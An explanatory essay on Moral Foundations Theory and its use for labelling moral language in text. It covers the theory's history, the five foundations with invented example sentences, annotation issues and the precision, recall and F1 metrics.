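# Moral Foundations Theory as a basis for analysing moral language in text

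## The theory in brief and how it came to be used on text

Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) is a theory in social and cultural psychology about where moral judgements come from and why they differ between people and cultures. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, and Jesse Graham and others have developed it since. In their account, moral judgements grow out of several kinds of intuition, which they call foundations. These intuitions are quick feelings that a person or an act is good or bad, and they arise without conscious reasoning. Humans evolved a readiness to acquire each kind, and each culture builds its own virtues, rules and stories on that readiness. The original list has five foundations, each with a positive and a negative pole: Care/Harm, Fairness/Cheating, Loyalty/Betrayal, Authority/Subversion and Purity/Degradation.

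*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), the main statement of the theory, reduces it to four claims. The mind has a "first draft" of morality before experience. Culture edits that draft as a child grows up. Intuition comes first and reasoning mostly follows, often to defend a verdict the person has already reached. There are several foundations because human ancestors faced several recurring social problems. Graham and colleagues accept that psychologists would have to abandon the theory if any of the four claims turned out to be false.

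The theory's four claims do not specify five foundations. Graham and colleagues write that they do not know how many there are, only that there is more than one, and they expected their list to change. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and others split Fairness into Equality and Proportionality. This matters for text analysis because text analysts borrowed the list. A researcher can doubt that people are born with a first draft of morality and still find the five labels useful for sorting sentences. The theory could also remain sound if a foundation were removed, even one already used to label thousands of tweets.

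MFT describes what people treat as moral and does not settle which moral judgements are right. Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative". They note that social conservatives in the United States see obedience as a virtue, while social liberals may see it as neutral or even as a vice. Text researchers nonetheless often call the positive pole of a foundation "virtue" and the negative pole "vice", and newcomers easily misread these labels as approval or disapproval. A coder would mark a speech that urges citizens to obey a dictator as "Authority, virtue" because it appeals to the positive pole of Authority, whether or not the coder approves of it.

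| Foundation | What it concerns | Name before 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Care/Harm | Protecting others, above all the vulnerable, from suffering | Harm/care |
| Fairness/Cheating | Honest cooperation, and people getting what is due to them | Fairness/reciprocity |
| Loyalty/Betrayal | Standing by one's own group | Ingroup/loyalty |
| Authority/Subversion | Respect for legitimate rank, leadership and tradition | Authority/respect |
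| Purity/Degradation | Keeping body and spirit free of contamination | Purity/sanctity |

The older names can confuse readers of the early papers. Only Harm/care pairs a bad thing with a good one. Fairness/reciprocity and Authority/respect each give two words for one concern. Many current sources also write Sanctity/Degradation for the fifth foundation, which is the same as Purity/Degradation.

### Why text analysts took it up

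One reason the theory came to be used on text is that a word list for it was available years before a large corpus of hand-labelled tweets existed. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, tested the theory in four ways. They asked people how relevant various concerns were to moral judgement, had them judge statements and scenarios, and recorded their reactions to taboo trade-offs. For the fourth study, they created the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) to count words related to each foundation in religious sermons. The dictionary has entries for both poles of each foundation. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, a later study of moral vocabulary, gives *compassion* and *brutality* as examples for Care/Harm. Anyone with a collection of text and a short script could use the dictionary to produce moral scores.

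The labels are also convenient because five foundations with two poles each make ten categories, few enough for a coder to remember and for a classifier (a model that learns from labelled examples to label new texts) to learn. Reinig, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis*, reviewed 116 papers published from 2014 to 2023 and found that 84 used MFT and another 25 used no particular theory. Of the papers built on MFT, about 46% used the ten polar labels and 38% used the five foundations without poles. Reinig and colleagues suspect this is because the existing word lists and datasets were already in those formats.

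If they are right, the popularity of the five foundations is weak evidence that moral language divides that way, because researchers would have kept using the scheme for compatibility with earlier work.

Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, argue more flatteringly that MFT suits computational work because it breaks morality into parts that researchers can examine separately, and because it covers values from many cultures. The first reason seems plainly true. The second may be a good reason to choose the theory, but most of the researchers who chose it worked on English. Reinig and colleagues counted only 18 studies of other languages, and only six of those released a new labelled dataset.

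### The person, the text and the reader

By far the most common aim in that survey, with 87 of the 116 papers, was to study values, stance or framing. The category covers papers about what a person or group cares about and papers about the rhetoric in a document. These are different objects of measurement, and a third, the reader's reaction, easily gets mixed in with them. An invented complaint about a town council helps to keep them apart:

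> The council betrayed its own residents. It let the strong take more than their share while the sick went without care. We should honor the nurses who stayed.

The usual way to find out how much a writer cares about loyalty in general is to ask them, using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes the 30-item version. Each foundation has six items, and a respondent's score on it is the sum of those items, between 6 and 36. The score describes a standing disposition, which the writer has even when they post nothing.

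The moral content of the text is distinct from the writer's own moral concerns. In these 28 words, somebody condemns a betrayal, and the content would be the same if a press officer who scores near the bottom on Loyalty had drafted them for a client.

Readers may also react differently to the same text. A resident may be angry at the council, a councillor may be angry at the writer, and a stranger may not care. These reactions don't change what the writer expressed, but each may affect what that reader notices.

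Researchers also try to infer people's moral foundations from what they write. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 users who had also filled in the MFQ, or about 40 posts each. The researchers join each user's posts into one document and have a model predict whether that user scored high or low on each foundation. The correct answers come from the questionnaire, so nobody has to decide what any single post expresses.

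Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, compared people's Facebook status updates with their questionnaire answers and found that people's moral concerns show in their language, but more strongly for some foundations than for others. The coding guide in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 16,123 hand-labelled Reddit comments, describes this result in more detail. People with stronger Care, Fairness and Purity concerns used more of the matching dictionary words, but Authority and Loyalty showed no such link. Methods that used all of a person's words predicted their concerns considerably better than methods that used only the openly moral ones. The word "betrayed" in the council text is therefore good evidence that the writer accuses the council of disloyalty, but poor evidence of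 how the writer would score on Loyalty.

A coder also sometimes needs to know something about the author to interpret a text. Trager and colleagues give the example of a message calling everything that is happening with abortion "reprehensible". From a civil rights supporter, it might be a complaint about women's rights, and the label would be Equality. From a conservative Christian, it might be an objection to abortion itself, perhaps labelled Purity. In their guide, they tell annotators to rely on objective clues where possible and otherwise to record low confidence.

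Sometimes a text describes another person, and coders may label that person's morality instead of the writer's. Reinig and colleagues discuss a Reddit comment whose writer finds the Dutch politician Geert Wilders worryingly close to fascism. One coder labelled it Authority, while the other two chose Equality, and one of those two added Care and Purity. Reinig and colleagues think the first coder was probably describing Wilders's morality and the others the commenter's. If so, the coders were answering different questions, and averaging their answers would not measure either person's morality.

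In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) show that labels depend partly on the reader who assigns them. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had marked as virtue, vice or absent for each foundation. Their model predicted individual labels clearly better when it received the annotator's identity along with the tweet than when it received the tweet alone. The labels therefore partly reflect stable habits of the annotators, though it is harder to say what kind of habits these are. Ren and colleagues interpret them as moral perspectives, but annotators might also differ in how literally they read or how readily they count an insinuation. Reinig and colleagues warn against inferring different values from different labels for much the same reason.

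### Labelling a short text by hand

The guide by Trager and colleagues has annotators ask first whether a foundation is present. It then suggests looking at whom or what the writer is judging, and whether the judgement is praise or blame, as a help in deciding which foundation it is. Applied to the council text, with the poles kept, that gives:

| Sentence | Labels | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The council betrayed its own residents. | Loyalty, negative | The writer blames a body for turning on its own people |
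| It let the strong take more than their share while the sick went without care. | Fairness, negative; Care, negative | Some people take more than is due to them, and vulnerable people suffer neglect |
| We should honor the nurses who stayed. | Loyalty, positive; Care, positive | The writer praises people who did not abandon the sick |

The first row is easy to label, and the second is almost as easy. Trager and colleagues label tweets about a "fair share" of wealth or taxes as Proportionality, so Fairness would probably become Proportionality under the newer list, although the contrast between the strong and the sick also gives some support to Equality.

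The third row is more debatable. No word in it means "loyal", so the Loyalty label depends entirely on "stayed". Some coders would add Authority because "honor" suggests respect. The labels above omit it because nothing in the sentence gives the nurses any rank. The first sentence does not count as "Authority, negative", although the writer attacks a governing body, because that pole is for complaints that someone has defied legitimate authority, and the writer is complaining about the council's own conduct.

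"Care" names the positive pole of its foundation, but the council text uses the word to describe a violation, in which the sick went *without* it. A program that only counts words would count it toward the positive pole, even though the writer is condemning neglect. Reinig and colleagues list negation among the known weaknesses of word lists. Trager and colleagues tell their annotators that a moral word suggests a moral expression but does not confirm it. They give the example of "fairly", which has nothing to do with justice in a phrase like "fairly universal protocol".

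### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers judge a tool by comparing its labels with labels that people assigned. Suppose people read 100 sentences and mark 10 as expressing Loyalty. A tool flags 8 sentences, and 6 of those are among the 10.

- Precision is the share of the tool's positive labels that are right: 6/8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the true cases that the tool finds: 6/10 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

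The harmonic mean stays near the lower of precision and recall, so a tool with high recall but low precision still gets a low F1. For example, a tool that flags all 100 sentences has perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, which gives an F1 of 0.18.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would give a much higher score. The tool in the example makes two false alarms and misses four cases, so it is right 94 times out of 100. But a useless tool that never flags anything would still be right 90 times out of 100. Moral labels are rare enough for this to be a practical problem. In the tweets that Ren and colleagues used, only 9.3% of the annotations for Purity mark it as present, so a program that always answered "absent" would agree with the annotators more than 90% of the time. They report F1 for that reason. Their figures are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate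 labels, which gives rare and common labels equal weight. The average over the five foundations rose from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100 when the model received the annotator's identity.

The "true cases" are human judgements, often majority votes. Trager and colleagues, for instance, count a label as present when at least half of a comment's annotators chose it. A high F1 therefore means that a tool's labels closely match those of a particular group of readers.

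Tools with the same F1 can give different totals, and both totals can be wrong. A second tool might flag 14 of the 100 sentences, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.57, its recall is 0.80, and its F1 is again 0.67. The first tool would report that 8% of the sentences express Loyalty and the second that 14% do, while the human labels give 10%. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) raises this problem for studies that label millions of posts and then compare communities, because such comparisons depend on counts and classification scores do not measure whether those counts are accurate.

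## Where the foundations are said to come from

The foundations grew out of an argument among psychologists about how many basic moral concerns people have. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the late 1960s, thought justice was the only one. He gave people dilemmas to resolve and traced how their answers changed from childhood on. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Answers grew more sophisticated over six stages, which Kohlberg attributed to role-taking. He thought children who practise seeing a situation from other people's positions come to understand why a rule is fair or unfair. Respect for authority and loyalty to a group appear at the fourth stage, but Graham and colleagues note that Kohlberg treated them as a step towards better moral reasoning.

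In 1982, Carol Gilligan objected to Kohlberg's view that morality rests on the single principle of justice. After interviewing women who faced an unwanted pregnancy, she argued for a second principle, an ethic of care, which does not follow from justice, and Kohlberg eventually agreed.

Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, defined morality in a way that included both principles. He held that moral rules concern justice, rights and welfare, and that most other social rules are conventions. Children seem to know the difference. They say that hitting is wrong everywhere, even where adults permit it, but that wearing ordinary clothes to school is wrong only if the school requires a uniform.

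The boundary between moral and conventional rules is less firm than these examples suggest. The philosopher Prinz, who criticises the idea of innate morality in *Is Morality Innate?*, points out that taking the last cookie without offering to share is a small offence against a moral rule, while going to work naked is a grave offence against a convention. Prinz suspects that most rules have both a moral and a conventional part. Wearing shoes indoors in Japan, for example, breaks a local custom and is also disrespectful. Anyone deciding whether a sentence about dress or table manners has moral content faces the same difficulty.

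The anthropologist Richard Shweder challenged the boundary between morality and convention. In the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, he and two colleagues asked people about 39 actions, many of them concerning food, clothing and forms of address, and compared the answers with those of Americans. Americans called some of the rules conventions, but the Indian respondents treated them as binding on everyone. Turiel and others reasonably replied that both groups might have been condemning harm, but with different beliefs about what causes it. One of the actions was a widow eating fish. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish would arouse her sexually and that she would then offend her dead husband's spirit, so they thought the act had a victim.

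Shweder later sorted moral talk around the world into three "ethics", according to what each protects:

- Autonomy protects individuals, through ideas such as harm, rights and justice. This is roughly Turiel's whole moral domain.
- Community protects groups and institutions, through duty, respect and loyalty.
- Divinity protects what is sacred in a person, through purity, sanctity and sin.

Alan Fiske, another anthropologist, proposed four models that people use to run their relationships. For example, a couple dividing the housework can pitch in without keeping track (communal sharing), let one of them decide (authority ranking), take strict turns (equality matching), or pay for each job in proportion to its difficulty (market pricing).

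Haidt had worked with both Shweder and Fiske and wanted to combine their schemes, but could not. Graham and colleagues explain that the schemes solve different problems, since Shweder was classifying what people say about morality and Fiske was analysing relationships. This is slightly awkward for text analysis, because Shweder's scheme was the one made for sorting moral talk, but text analysts adopted Moral Foundations Theory, which came from an attempt to connect anthropology with evolution.

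### Offences without a victim

Turiel's reply about hidden harm called for a better test, and Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, designed one. They wrote stories about acts that feel wrong but hurt nobody, and then asked respondents directly whether anyone was hurt. A woman cuts up an old national flag to clean her bathroom. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave each week. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. (Only adults heard the last one, and the Philadelphia Board of Education refused to let the researchers read the kissing story to public school children.)

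They interviewed 360 people in Recife and Porto Alegre in Brazil and in Philadelphia. In each city they recruited 30 adults and 30 children of high socioeconomic status, and the same numbers of low status. They used two of the six questions after each story to judge whether a respondent treated the act as a moral matter: should someone stop or punish the actor, and would the custom be wrong even in a country where it was common? The table gives the adults' answers as the average percentage of the five stories.

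| Adults | Someone was harmed | It would bother me | It is wrong to some degree | Stop or punish the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 40 | 61 | 91 | 63 |
| Recife, high status | 41 | 50 | 63 | 35 |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 51 | 63 | 78 | 57 |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 35 | 44 | 59 | 34 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 34 | 73 | 85 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, high status | 28 | 65 | 40 | 19 |

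The groups did not differ significantly in how much harm they saw in the acts, but they differed greatly in what they wanted done about them. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers from respondents who called the act both harmless and offensive, the gap in Philadelphia grew to 78% versus 16%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people moralize only what they think hurts someone.

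Class mattered more than country. The researchers had also expected a clear difference between cities but found only weak signs of one, and Haidt has since described the variation between classes as much greater than that between the two nations. However, the samples are small and uneven. In Philadelphia, all the high-status respondents were White university students or private school pupils and all the low-status ones were Black, so the effect of class there can't be separated from race and other differences.

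In the second column, the Philadelphia students said that 65% of the stories would bother them, slightly more than the poorer adults of Recife said. Though disgusted, the students wanted to stop or punish the actor in only 19% of the stories. Among the groups that did moralize, feelings of offence predicted judgements better than perceived harm did. But a bad feeling does not become a moral judgement on its own, and whatever turns it into one varies with a person's upbringing.

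### Judgement first, reasons afterwards

In later interviews, Haidt and others told people a story about adult siblings, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately said it was wrong and then looked for a reason. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, then remembered that the siblings had used contraception and had not been harmed emotionally. Many ended by saying that they could not explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt uses the term "moral dumbfounding" for when a person runs out of reasons, often to their surprise, but keeps the verdict.

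Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, built a general account on such cases, the social intuitionist model. It has six links:

1. An intuition produces a judgement.
2. The person searches for arguments to support the judgement already made.
3. The person puts those arguments to other people. When they persuade, they do so by setting off new intuitions in the listener.
4. Friends and allies shift a person's judgement merely by making their own known.
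5. Occasionally someone reasons to a conclusion against a first intuition, mostly when that intuition is weak.
6. Someone who imagines another person's position may have a second intuition that competes with the first.

Kohlberg's tradition concentrated on the last two. Haidt thinks the first four account for most moral judgment, so people reason more like a lawyer defending a client than like a judge. Reasoning still matters to moral life in the model, but mainly when people reason with each other.

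Dumbfounding gives this only limited support. It shows that people sometimes keep a verdict after their reasons for it fail, but those reasons may still have mattered. A respondent may doubt that the siblings came to no harm, or may be thinking of what usually happens in such cases. Most adults asked about the 1993 kissing story named some possible harm. Taboos are also the cases where one would most expect gut feeling to decide the verdict. Haidt drew much of his other evidence from research outside morality, and he offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact.

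If the model is roughly right, it gives a further reason not to infer a writer's own concerns from a text. Most moral writing belongs to the third link. A newspaper column contains the arguments its writer hopes will move readers, which may not resemble whatever moved the writer. In 2004, Haidt and Joseph advised supporters of gay marriage that they might persuade conservatives better by talking about order and stability than about rights. A campaigner who took that advice would write text that reflects the audience's moral concerns rather than their own.

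### How the list came together

The social intuitionist model does not specify which intuitions people have. To identify them, Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, drew on five existing works. Donald Brown's catalogue of human universals and Fiske's book on relational models aimed to describe what all cultures share. Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky's theory of values and Shweder's three ethics described how cultures differ, and Frans de Waal described the building blocks of morality in other primates. Haidt and Joseph listed the kinds of social situation that these authors said people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad, and gave each kind one vote for every author who mentioned it.

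Three items got all five votes: suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy. These became, in later terms, Care, Fairness and Authority.

Haidt and Joseph arrived at purity differently. They observed that the laws of Judaism, Hinduism, Islam and many traditional societies regulate menstruation, food, bathing, sex and the handling of corpses in great detail, which makes little sense if morality is only about how people treat each other. They proposed that disgust first protected human ancestors from microbes and parasites, and that cultures later based rules on it.

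Haidt and Joseph's 2004 essay thus had four foundations. It treats loyalty, the remaining one, as a virtue of hierarchy, though it bases loyalty between friends on reciprocity. Only a footnote suggests an "ingroup" module as the best candidate for a fifth, originally concerned with the boundaries of a group of kin living together. Graham and colleagues later wrote that Haidt and Joseph had identified five candidates in 2004, which simplifies the history a little. By 2007 the list had five entries. Haidt and Joseph (2022) defend five domains in *La mente moral*, the Spanish translation of a 2007 chapter, and Haidt and Graham (2007) use them in *When morality opposes justice* to compare liberals with conservatives.

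The tally is modest evidence. It measured agreement among five authors, two of whom Haidt had worked with, and a different set of books might have produced a different list. The essay gives no scores for the items that were left out. These limits don't make the list wrong, and Haidt and Joseph wrote that there were probably many more modules. But text analysts who use the five categories should know that nobody derived them by collecting moral language and seeing how it clustered.

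### A first draft, and how a culture edits it

Graham and colleagues call the foundations innate, meaning "organized in advance of experience". This is a weaker claim than saying that babies are born with moral rules. They borrow the image of a first draft written by the genes from the psychologist Gary Marcus.

Their main illustration is an experiment that Mineka and Cook published in 1988. Young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to either a plastic snake or plastic flowers. One viewing was enough to make the young monkeys afraid of the snake, but the flower video had no effect. The monkeys had to learn the fear, so it was not inborn, but they were ready to learn to fear snakes and not flowers. Psychologists call this readiness preparedness.

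Graham and colleagues think moral learning works in the same way. They suggest that children probably pick up vengefulness easily from angry role models, and that hearing stories about loving one's enemies every Sunday for twenty years would probably have much less effect. Both claims are conjectures. The monkey evidence shows that preparedness exists, but showing that children are prepared to learn about cheating or rank requires separate evidence.

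Haidt and Joseph proposed in 2004 that this readiness consists of modules, small mental mechanisms that respond quickly and automatically to one kind of input. They adopted a distinction from the anthropologist Dan Sperber that Graham and colleagues later put in simpler words. A module's original triggers are the things it evolved to detect, and its current triggers are all the things that now set it off. Care evolved to detect signs of distress in one's own child, but pictures of baby seals now trigger it too. Fairness evolved to detect partners who cheat, and a vending machine that keeps the money can now set it off.

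Cultures can greatly expand the range of current triggers. According to Haidt and Joseph, adults teach racism by presenting a group as dirty, which triggers disgust, or as cheats, which triggers anger. Hitler presented Jews as both. A coder may therefore label such propaganda Purity or Fairness, even though its purpose is cruelty.

Experience also adds knowledge that was not in the innate first draft. Graham and colleagues describe a girl in a traditional Hindu household who often has to bow to elders, to guests and before the gods. When she meets a respected politician for the first time as an adult, she begins to bow without thinking, and the feeling of deference comes with the movement. A girl in a secular American home gets no such practice and may grow up with little ability to notice rank or respond to it. According to the theory, both girls started with the same readiness, which the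 authors call the Authority foundation, but only the first girl built much on it.

Variation in the meaning of virtue words causes the most trouble for analysing language. Haidt and Joseph give the example of "honor", which can mean integrity (belonging with reciprocity), chivalry (hierarchy) or chastity (purity). If that is right, no word list can assign "honor" a single correct foundation. A tool has to identify which meaning the writer intends, and that may vary by country and century.

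### The four claims as premises

With these pieces in place, each of the theory's four claims can stand as a premise with its own support:

1. *Nativism* (there is a first draft). Without one, people could pass on any morality they liked to their children. In the 2007 chapter, Haidt and Joseph cite the Chinese people's communes and the Israeli kibbutzim, which tried and failed to overcome people's preference for sharing goods with close kin.
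2. *Cultural learning* (experience edits the draft). Otherwise moralities would be the same everywhere, and the studies in India and Brazil found that they are not.
3. *Intuitionism* (intuition comes before reasoning). The support is dumbfounding, together with general research on automatic judgement.
4. *Pluralism* (there are several foundations). Evolution tends to patch together a solution for each recurring problem instead of designing one for all.

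The first and fourth claims together imply that people are ready to acquire several kinds of moral concern. The second explains why societies still end up with different moralities, and the third gives researchers a reason to study quick reactions as well as careful arguments. The four claims are easier to separate than the theory's proponents suggest when they say that it would fail if any one of them were false. A person can believe that culture shapes morality and that emotion drives it, and still deny that people are born with a first draft of morality. Prinz holds roughly this position.

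### The dispute over innateness

Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland published the best-known criticism of the first premise in 2011. They objected that Haidt and Joseph used "innate" and "module" ambiguously, and that the proposed modules did not fit what neuroscientists knew about the brain's organization and development. They argued that a claim of innateness needs support from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology, or must at least be consistent with them.

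Haidt and Joseph replied the same year with a more detailed account of moral modules. Graham and colleagues, who include Haidt, later conceded that the earlier accounts had been vague in places and agreed that studies of children are a crucial test. They refused to look for genes, arguing that no known set of genes at the time explained even 5% of the differences in people's height, so a requirement to identify the genes behind loyalty would rule out every nativist theory in psychology. They define a module as a mechanism with a special job, wherever its parts lie in the brain, and do not regard each foundation as a spot there. A reader who dislikes the idea of modules can drop it and keep the idea of a first draft.

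This answers the demand for genes and circuits well enough, but without modules, the claim is only that something in the mind, organized before experience, makes some moral lessons easier to learn than others. Few psychologists would deny that, and it does little to explain why the list contains these foundations and not others.

Prinz counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to it, and argues that morality may not meet this test. Fleas in a circus seem to play catch, but they have no instinct for ball games. Their trainer has coated the ball with a chemical they dislike, and each flea is just pushing it away. Morality might similarly be built from disgust, anger and sympathy, which evolved for other purposes. Every society has found that it can shape behaviour by punishing children so that they attach these emotions to certain acts. Purity would then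 be a learned extension of disgust and not a moral faculty. Prinz cites the American students in the 1993 study, who found the man with the chicken disgusting but not immoral.

Prinz also uses a study of bargaining in fifteen small-scale societies. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Western players offer about 45% on average. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, the average was 26% and the most common offer was 15%. Prinz connects this with how they live, farming small family plots and depending little on people outside the family. But the result also fits Haidt and Joseph's theory, because they expect culture to decide what counts as a fair share. Prinz himself says that people nearly everywhere reject extremely unequal offers.

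Haidt and Joseph disagree with Prinz about purity less than it first appears. Both sides hold that disgust evolved to protect against disease and that cultures extended it to conduct. Haidt and Joseph call the result a moral module and Prinz calls it a by-product, but much of that disagreement is about the meaning of "innate". The argument from failed communes is also weak against Prinz, because it challenges the view that every morality is equally easy to learn. Prinz grants that the emotions are inborn, which would make some moralities easier to teach than others.

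If children are prepared for moral content as such, they should learn a rule about cheating or rank faster than an arbitrary rule that adults enforce with just as much emotion. If Prinz is right, they should learn both equally fast, because only the emotion affects the learning. An experiment like the one with the monkeys could in principle separate the two views. Until one does, the weaker reading of nativism looks safe, but the stronger one, which posits a dedicated moral faculty for each foundation, looks unproven.

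### Which premises a text analyst needs

The labels can be useful even if nativism is false, since a coder can recognize a complaint about betrayal whether the concern with loyalty comes from evolution or from school. Labelling requires a modest form of pluralism, in which the categories cover most moral talk in the texts being studied and readers can tell them apart. Coders can test both conditions directly. Shweder's three ethics, or a scheme with no evolutionary explanation, would also qualify if they met the same conditions.

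Researchers can also describe what a text expresses without assuming intuitionism. They need that assumption when they treat the wording as evidence of the writer's gut reactions. But intuitionism also weakens that evidence, because it implies that the reasons people write down are a poor record of what produced their judgements.

Cultural learning is the most important premise for analysts to consider. If societies attach different acts and different virtue words to the same foundation, a dictionary built on American English may fail in Brazil, or in another part of Philadelphia. Nativism also matters, but only to analysts who choose the five foundations because they expect them to apply everywhere. Proof that the foundations are innate would give these analysts some reason to look for the same five concerns in a new language, but they would still have to find out which words express them.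 Without that proof, they would have to check the categories as well as the vocabulary.

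## The five foundations defined and told apart

Coders must agree on what each category covers before they can check whether the categories suit their texts. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) has the tightest wording so far, with one line for each foundation. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the societies psychologists usually study.) Older papers add an evolutionary explanation, the emotions, and lists of virtues and vices, but they are not always consistent with the newer wording or with each other.

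Graham and colleagues summarize the original five in a table, slightly reworded here:

| Foundation | Adaptive challenge | Original triggers | Current triggers | Typical emotions | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care/Harm | Protecting and caring for children | Suffering, distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | Caring, kindness |
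| Fairness/Cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Fairness, justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty/Betrayal | Forming coalitions that hold together | Threat or challenge to the group | Sports teams, nations | Pride in the group, rage at traitors | Loyalty, patriotism, self-sacrifice |
| Authority/Subversion | Forging good relationships within a hierarchy | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear | Obedience, deference |
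| Purity/Degradation | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, "deviant sexuality" | Disgust | Temperance, chastity, piety, cleanliness |

The challenges and original triggers are hypotheses about the distant past, so a coder cannot identify them from a sentence. The emotions seem more useful, though an angry tone does not identify a foundation because anger or rage appears in three of the five rows. The current triggers are things that provoke a reaction in some people. Graham and colleagues list immigration under Purity because some people react to immigrants with disgust, not as a claim about immigrants themselves.

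These invented sentences express one foundation each:

| Foundation | Positive pole | Negative pole | Most easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care/Harm | She sat up three nights with a neighbour's sick child. | They left the dog chained in the sun without water. | Fairness |
| Fairness/Cheating | He handed back the extra change. | She copied the essay and took the prize. | Loyalty |
| Loyalty/Betrayal | The old crew stuck together after the factory closed. | He sold our plans to the other team. | Authority |
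| Authority/Subversion | Stand up when the judge comes in. | Those pupils had no right to shout down their headteacher. | Loyalty |
| Purity/Degradation | Take off your shoes, this is holy ground. | He has turned his body into a sewer. | Care |

Researchers often call Care and Fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

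### Care/Harm

Atari and colleagues define Care as "intuitions about avoiding emotional and physical damage to another individual". Human children depend on adults for an unusually long time, and Graham and colleagues argue that Care evolved because mothers who reacted at once to a child's hunger or injury raised more children than those who were slower to notice. Trager and colleagues list kindness, gentleness and nurturing as the virtues of Care, and meanness, violence and abuse as its vices.

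Harm under the Care foundation can be emotional as well as physical. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* uses the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of one-sentence descriptions of behaviour, each meant to violate a single foundation. In one Care vignette, a woman comments aloud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans.

Care and Fairness are easy to confuse because people who are treated unfairly are usually harmed too. Trager and colleagues give "exploit" as a typical word for the negative pole of Care, but an exploiter also gets more out of a bargain than is due. One way to tell the two foundations apart is to ask whether the complaint would still hold if nobody had been hurt. In a Fairness vignette, a boy goes to the front of a queue because a friend works there. This looks like cheating even if the people behind him lose only a minute.

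### Fairness/Cheating

In the five-foundation scheme, Fairness covers cooperation, justice and reciprocity. Two partners who trade favours both gain, but each is tempted to take a favour and give nothing back. Graham and colleagues argue that people whose feelings pushed them to play "tit for tat" did better than people who had to work out every move using general intelligence. Anger leads people to punish cheats, while gratitude and guilt lead them to return favours. The 2023 paper doesn't define Fairness because it replaces the foundation with two others.

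"Cheating" names the negative pole of Fairness, but Trager and colleagues also list it among the vices of Loyalty, next to abandonment and treason. This is probably because people use the word for infidelity as well as for dishonesty in exams. A seller who lies to a stranger about a used car violates only Fairness. If the buyer is the seller's brother, a writer describing the sale may think lying to a relative is worse than the lost money, and then Loyalty also applies.

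### Equal shares and shares by merit

Suppose three people pick apples together and earn a bonus of £600. Ana fills 60 crates, Ben 30 and Cara 10.

| Way of dividing | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £200 | £200 | £200 |
| Shares by crates picked | £360 | £180 | £60 |

Each row follows a principle that people call fair but breaks the one the other row follows. Someone who wants equal shares will object to the second row because Ana gets six times as much as Cara. Someone who wants shares by merit will object to the first row because Ana loses £160 of what she earned, most of it to Cara.

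Atari and colleagues turn these two principles into separate foundations. They define Equality as "intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcome for individuals" and Proportionality as "intuitions about individuals getting rewarded in proportion to their merit or contribution". They borrow the detail from Tage Rai and Alan Fiske, for whom equality includes an equal say, an equal chance, identical shares and the return of like for like. Proportionality, for Rai and Fiske, includes rewards that match effort and punishments that match guilt. Trager and colleagues list discrimination and prejudice as vices of Equality, and corruption and nepotism as vices of Proportionality.

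Equality and Proportionality are separate concerns, not opposite ends of one scale. If the foreman gives the whole £600 to a nephew who picked nothing, he violates both. A person can also care about both, like the Americans Atari and colleagues mention who want merit to count in decisions and still work to reduce inequality. A low score on Proportionality therefore doesn't show that a person favours equal shares. They may prefer to divide the money by need and give more to Cara because her child is ill, which is a concern of Care.

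Ana and Cara might each write "the bonus was unfair" about different divisions of the money. In the older scheme, both sentences are Fairness, negative, which is right but hides that the women want opposite things. In the newer scheme, the reader cannot label either sentence without knowing how the foreman divided the money. Atari and colleagues met this problem while writing survey items. The statement that lawmakers should above all ensure fair treatment for everyone did not clearly belong to either foundation.

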